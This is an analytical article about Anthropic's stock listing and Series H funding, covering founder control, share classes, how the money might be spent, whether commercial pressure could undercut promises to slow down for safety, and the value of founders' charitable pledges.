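Founder control can end if fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 consecutive days. This starts a 450-day transition, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board then splits into three groups of directors with three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so an outsider could not replace it all at once. The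 trust would become the most powerful body in the company. Mowshowitz doubts that this would do much for safety, because he sees the trust as a good governance body without a particular focus on AI safety.

Amazon, Google and other strategic partners hold most of the non-voting ordinary shares, known as Class N. Their influence comes from contract terms, such as one that lets Google make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Class N shares generally become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

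That left the May investors with few ways to pressure Anthropic. They could sell when the rules allowed it, complain in public or refuse to invest again. Refusing to invest is now a much weaker threat, as The Irish Times reports that Anthropic indicated the listing was probably its last sale of shares for the foreseeable future.

### What Anthropic said it would do with the money

Anthropic expected the Series H to advance its safety and interpretability research, expand its computing capacity, and scale its products and partnerships. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Anthropic listed safety first but didn't say how much it would spend on each item, and it described the November share sale only as being for "general corporate purposes".

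Anthropic's accounts separate the computing that serves customers from the computing for research and training, but do not show how much of the research concerns safety. The closest public figure is the $200 million Anthropic has committed to studying AI's economic effects, rather than safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. That is 0.3% of the Series H.

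A published safety budget would still need careful reading, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful to customers, and a company can count its cost as either safety or product spending. But if Anthropic reported the figure every year using the same definition, readers could see whether safety spending was keeping up with the company's other spending.

### Why a safety-minded developer might want $65 billion

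Studying how the most capable models fail requires access to them, and training them is extremely expensive. A frontier developer can also have much more influence than a small laboratory that publishes the same ideas. Rivals may copy its safety methods if customers come to expect them, and governments are more likely to consult a company whose systems they need to understand.

Turning down the money might have achieved little. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, and investors who could not buy Anthropic shares could have backed its competitors. The most capable models might then have come from companies that cared less about safety.

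Cash can also make a company more independent. After the listing, Anthropic had about $230 billion, enough to pay for roughly two years of computing at the average rate due through 2030, even with no revenue. A company about to run out of money may have to release a model that a company with that much cash could hold back. Amodei made a similar argument on the day of the listing, saying the company's stronger finances strengthened "our resolve to do the right thing".

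Anthropic has already accepted some losses on principle. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude. But that dispute was about how a customer could use existing models, and giving up one customer's business is much easier than letting rivals move ahead.

The argument's weakness is that it can justify a funding round of any size. More money always buys a stronger position at the frontier, and Anthropic can keep putting off using that position for safety.

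### Why the price might make it harder to slow down

When Anthropic had raised only $7 billion, Time was already asking whether its structure could withstand pressure from large backers. Nobody can sue Anthropic for failing to justify its $900 billion valuation, and the investors who bought in at that price have few votes, so the pressure to grow comes from sources other than lawsuits or shareholder votes.

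Much of the financial pressure on Anthropic comes from the fixed payments in its computing contracts. The company could take on such large commitments partly because investors valued it so highly. Its cash would cover a pause of a year or two, but after that it would need revenue to make the payments.

Slowing down would also make the price much harder to justify. If revenue stood still for six months after October, the annual growth needed to reach Rolfes's 2030 level would rise from 48–59% to 57–71%. Because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recently released models, a long delay could reduce its existing sales too.

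Employees feel this directly because the company pays them partly in shares. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave when its board removed Altman. Many held valuable equity, though they may have had other reasons. At Anthropic, the founders and employees who can apparently overrule the trust own shares that would probably lose value in a long pause, while the trustees have no such stake.

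The money may also speed up competition, because rivals have reason to buy more computing when Anthropic does. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan in the S-1 as using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic says it must do to avoid losing to competitors. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports that Anthropic warned in the same document that AI-assisted research could make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety measures. Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than any insurer would cover.

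Companies list every danger they can think of in this part of a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that a disaster is likely. The business plan is better evidence for the critics because it describes what Anthropic intends to do with its money.

Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, which could cost them money, and asked them not to see their investment in "purely transactional terms". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the public benefit duty. Demand was so strong in both May and November that any such discount must have been small, either because investors were happy to pay for the mission or because they did not expect it to cost them much.

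### What conduct would tell the two views apart

Protesters gathered outside the Nasdaq building on the day Anthropic listed. Inside, Amodei promised that the company would not bend to "business or political pressure". He also said it would take as long as necessary in training and deploying its AI systems to be confident that they were safe.

This sounds firmer than the S-1. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work within the company, but will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. The two positions are consistent only if Anthropic never has to choose between falling behind and going ahead without confidence.

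The most informative test would come if evaluators objected to a model when a rival was about to release something similar and waiting would cost Anthropic significant revenue. If Anthropic waited anyway, that would be strong evidence that the funding had given it the freedom to be careful. If it released the model, or changed its safety standards shortly beforehand, the critics' explanation would be the better one. A delay with no competitor close behind, or a release that the evaluators supported, would prove little.

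Holding back a release is also only a partial test of Amodei's promise. Anthropic could keep a model from customers and still use it to build the next one, so it would lose sales but might not slow the race. The promise also covered training, so a pause in training would be better evidence that he meant it.

Another test would come if the trust replaced a director over a safety dispute. The founders and employees could then accept the decision or overrule it. Years without such a dispute would be hard to interpret, because the company might be behaving well or the trustees might be avoiding conflict.

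### Gifts that grew with the valuation

The higher share price greatly increased the value of shares that Anthropic's founders and employees give to charity, though none of the $65 billion was for charity. The company may match employees' donations. For staff who received job offers on or after 17 May 2024, it gives one non-voting share for each share they donate, according to Protos. The October match came to about 28 million shares, which Anthropic valued at about $2 billion.

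The founders have promised far more, 80% of their equity. They held about 1.7 billion shares between them at the end of September, according to Financial Express, so the pledge covers roughly 1.36 billion.

| Gift | At the Series G price | At the Series H price | At the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|---|
| October match, 28 million shares | $0.7 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Founders' pledge, 1.36 billion shares | $35 billion | $80 billion | $113 billion |

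In November, Fortune (2026) valued the founders' pledge at $112 billion, almost the same as the last figure in the table. The May deal alone added about $45 billion to the pledge's value.

Anthropic has also said it will put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Including the founders' pledges and the matching programme, roughly a fifth of the company's shares are intended for public benefit, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*.

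Most of this is still a promise, and the founders can change their minds because nobody can enforce their pledges, as Washington Jewish Week's *The Promise of Billions* notes. Anthropic owns the fund, which is a company, outright. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, said in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the fund need not give anything away and that Anthropic could take the money back. The October match was about 1% of the shares that Anthropic says are intended for public benefit.

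The gifts do little to reduce the founders' control. Rijo reports that matching shares carry no votes and that two charities have permanently given Amodei the right to vote their Anthropic shares.

Some of the money may go to AI safety. Many of Anthropic's founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours causes such as AI safety and global health. Independent safety groups could become much better funded, but those that receive or hope for Anthropic shares would have a reason to want the price to rise. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that such organisations tend to shift their programmes "toward where the money is". A safety group that depends on Anthropic's wealth may find it harder to call for the company to slow down.
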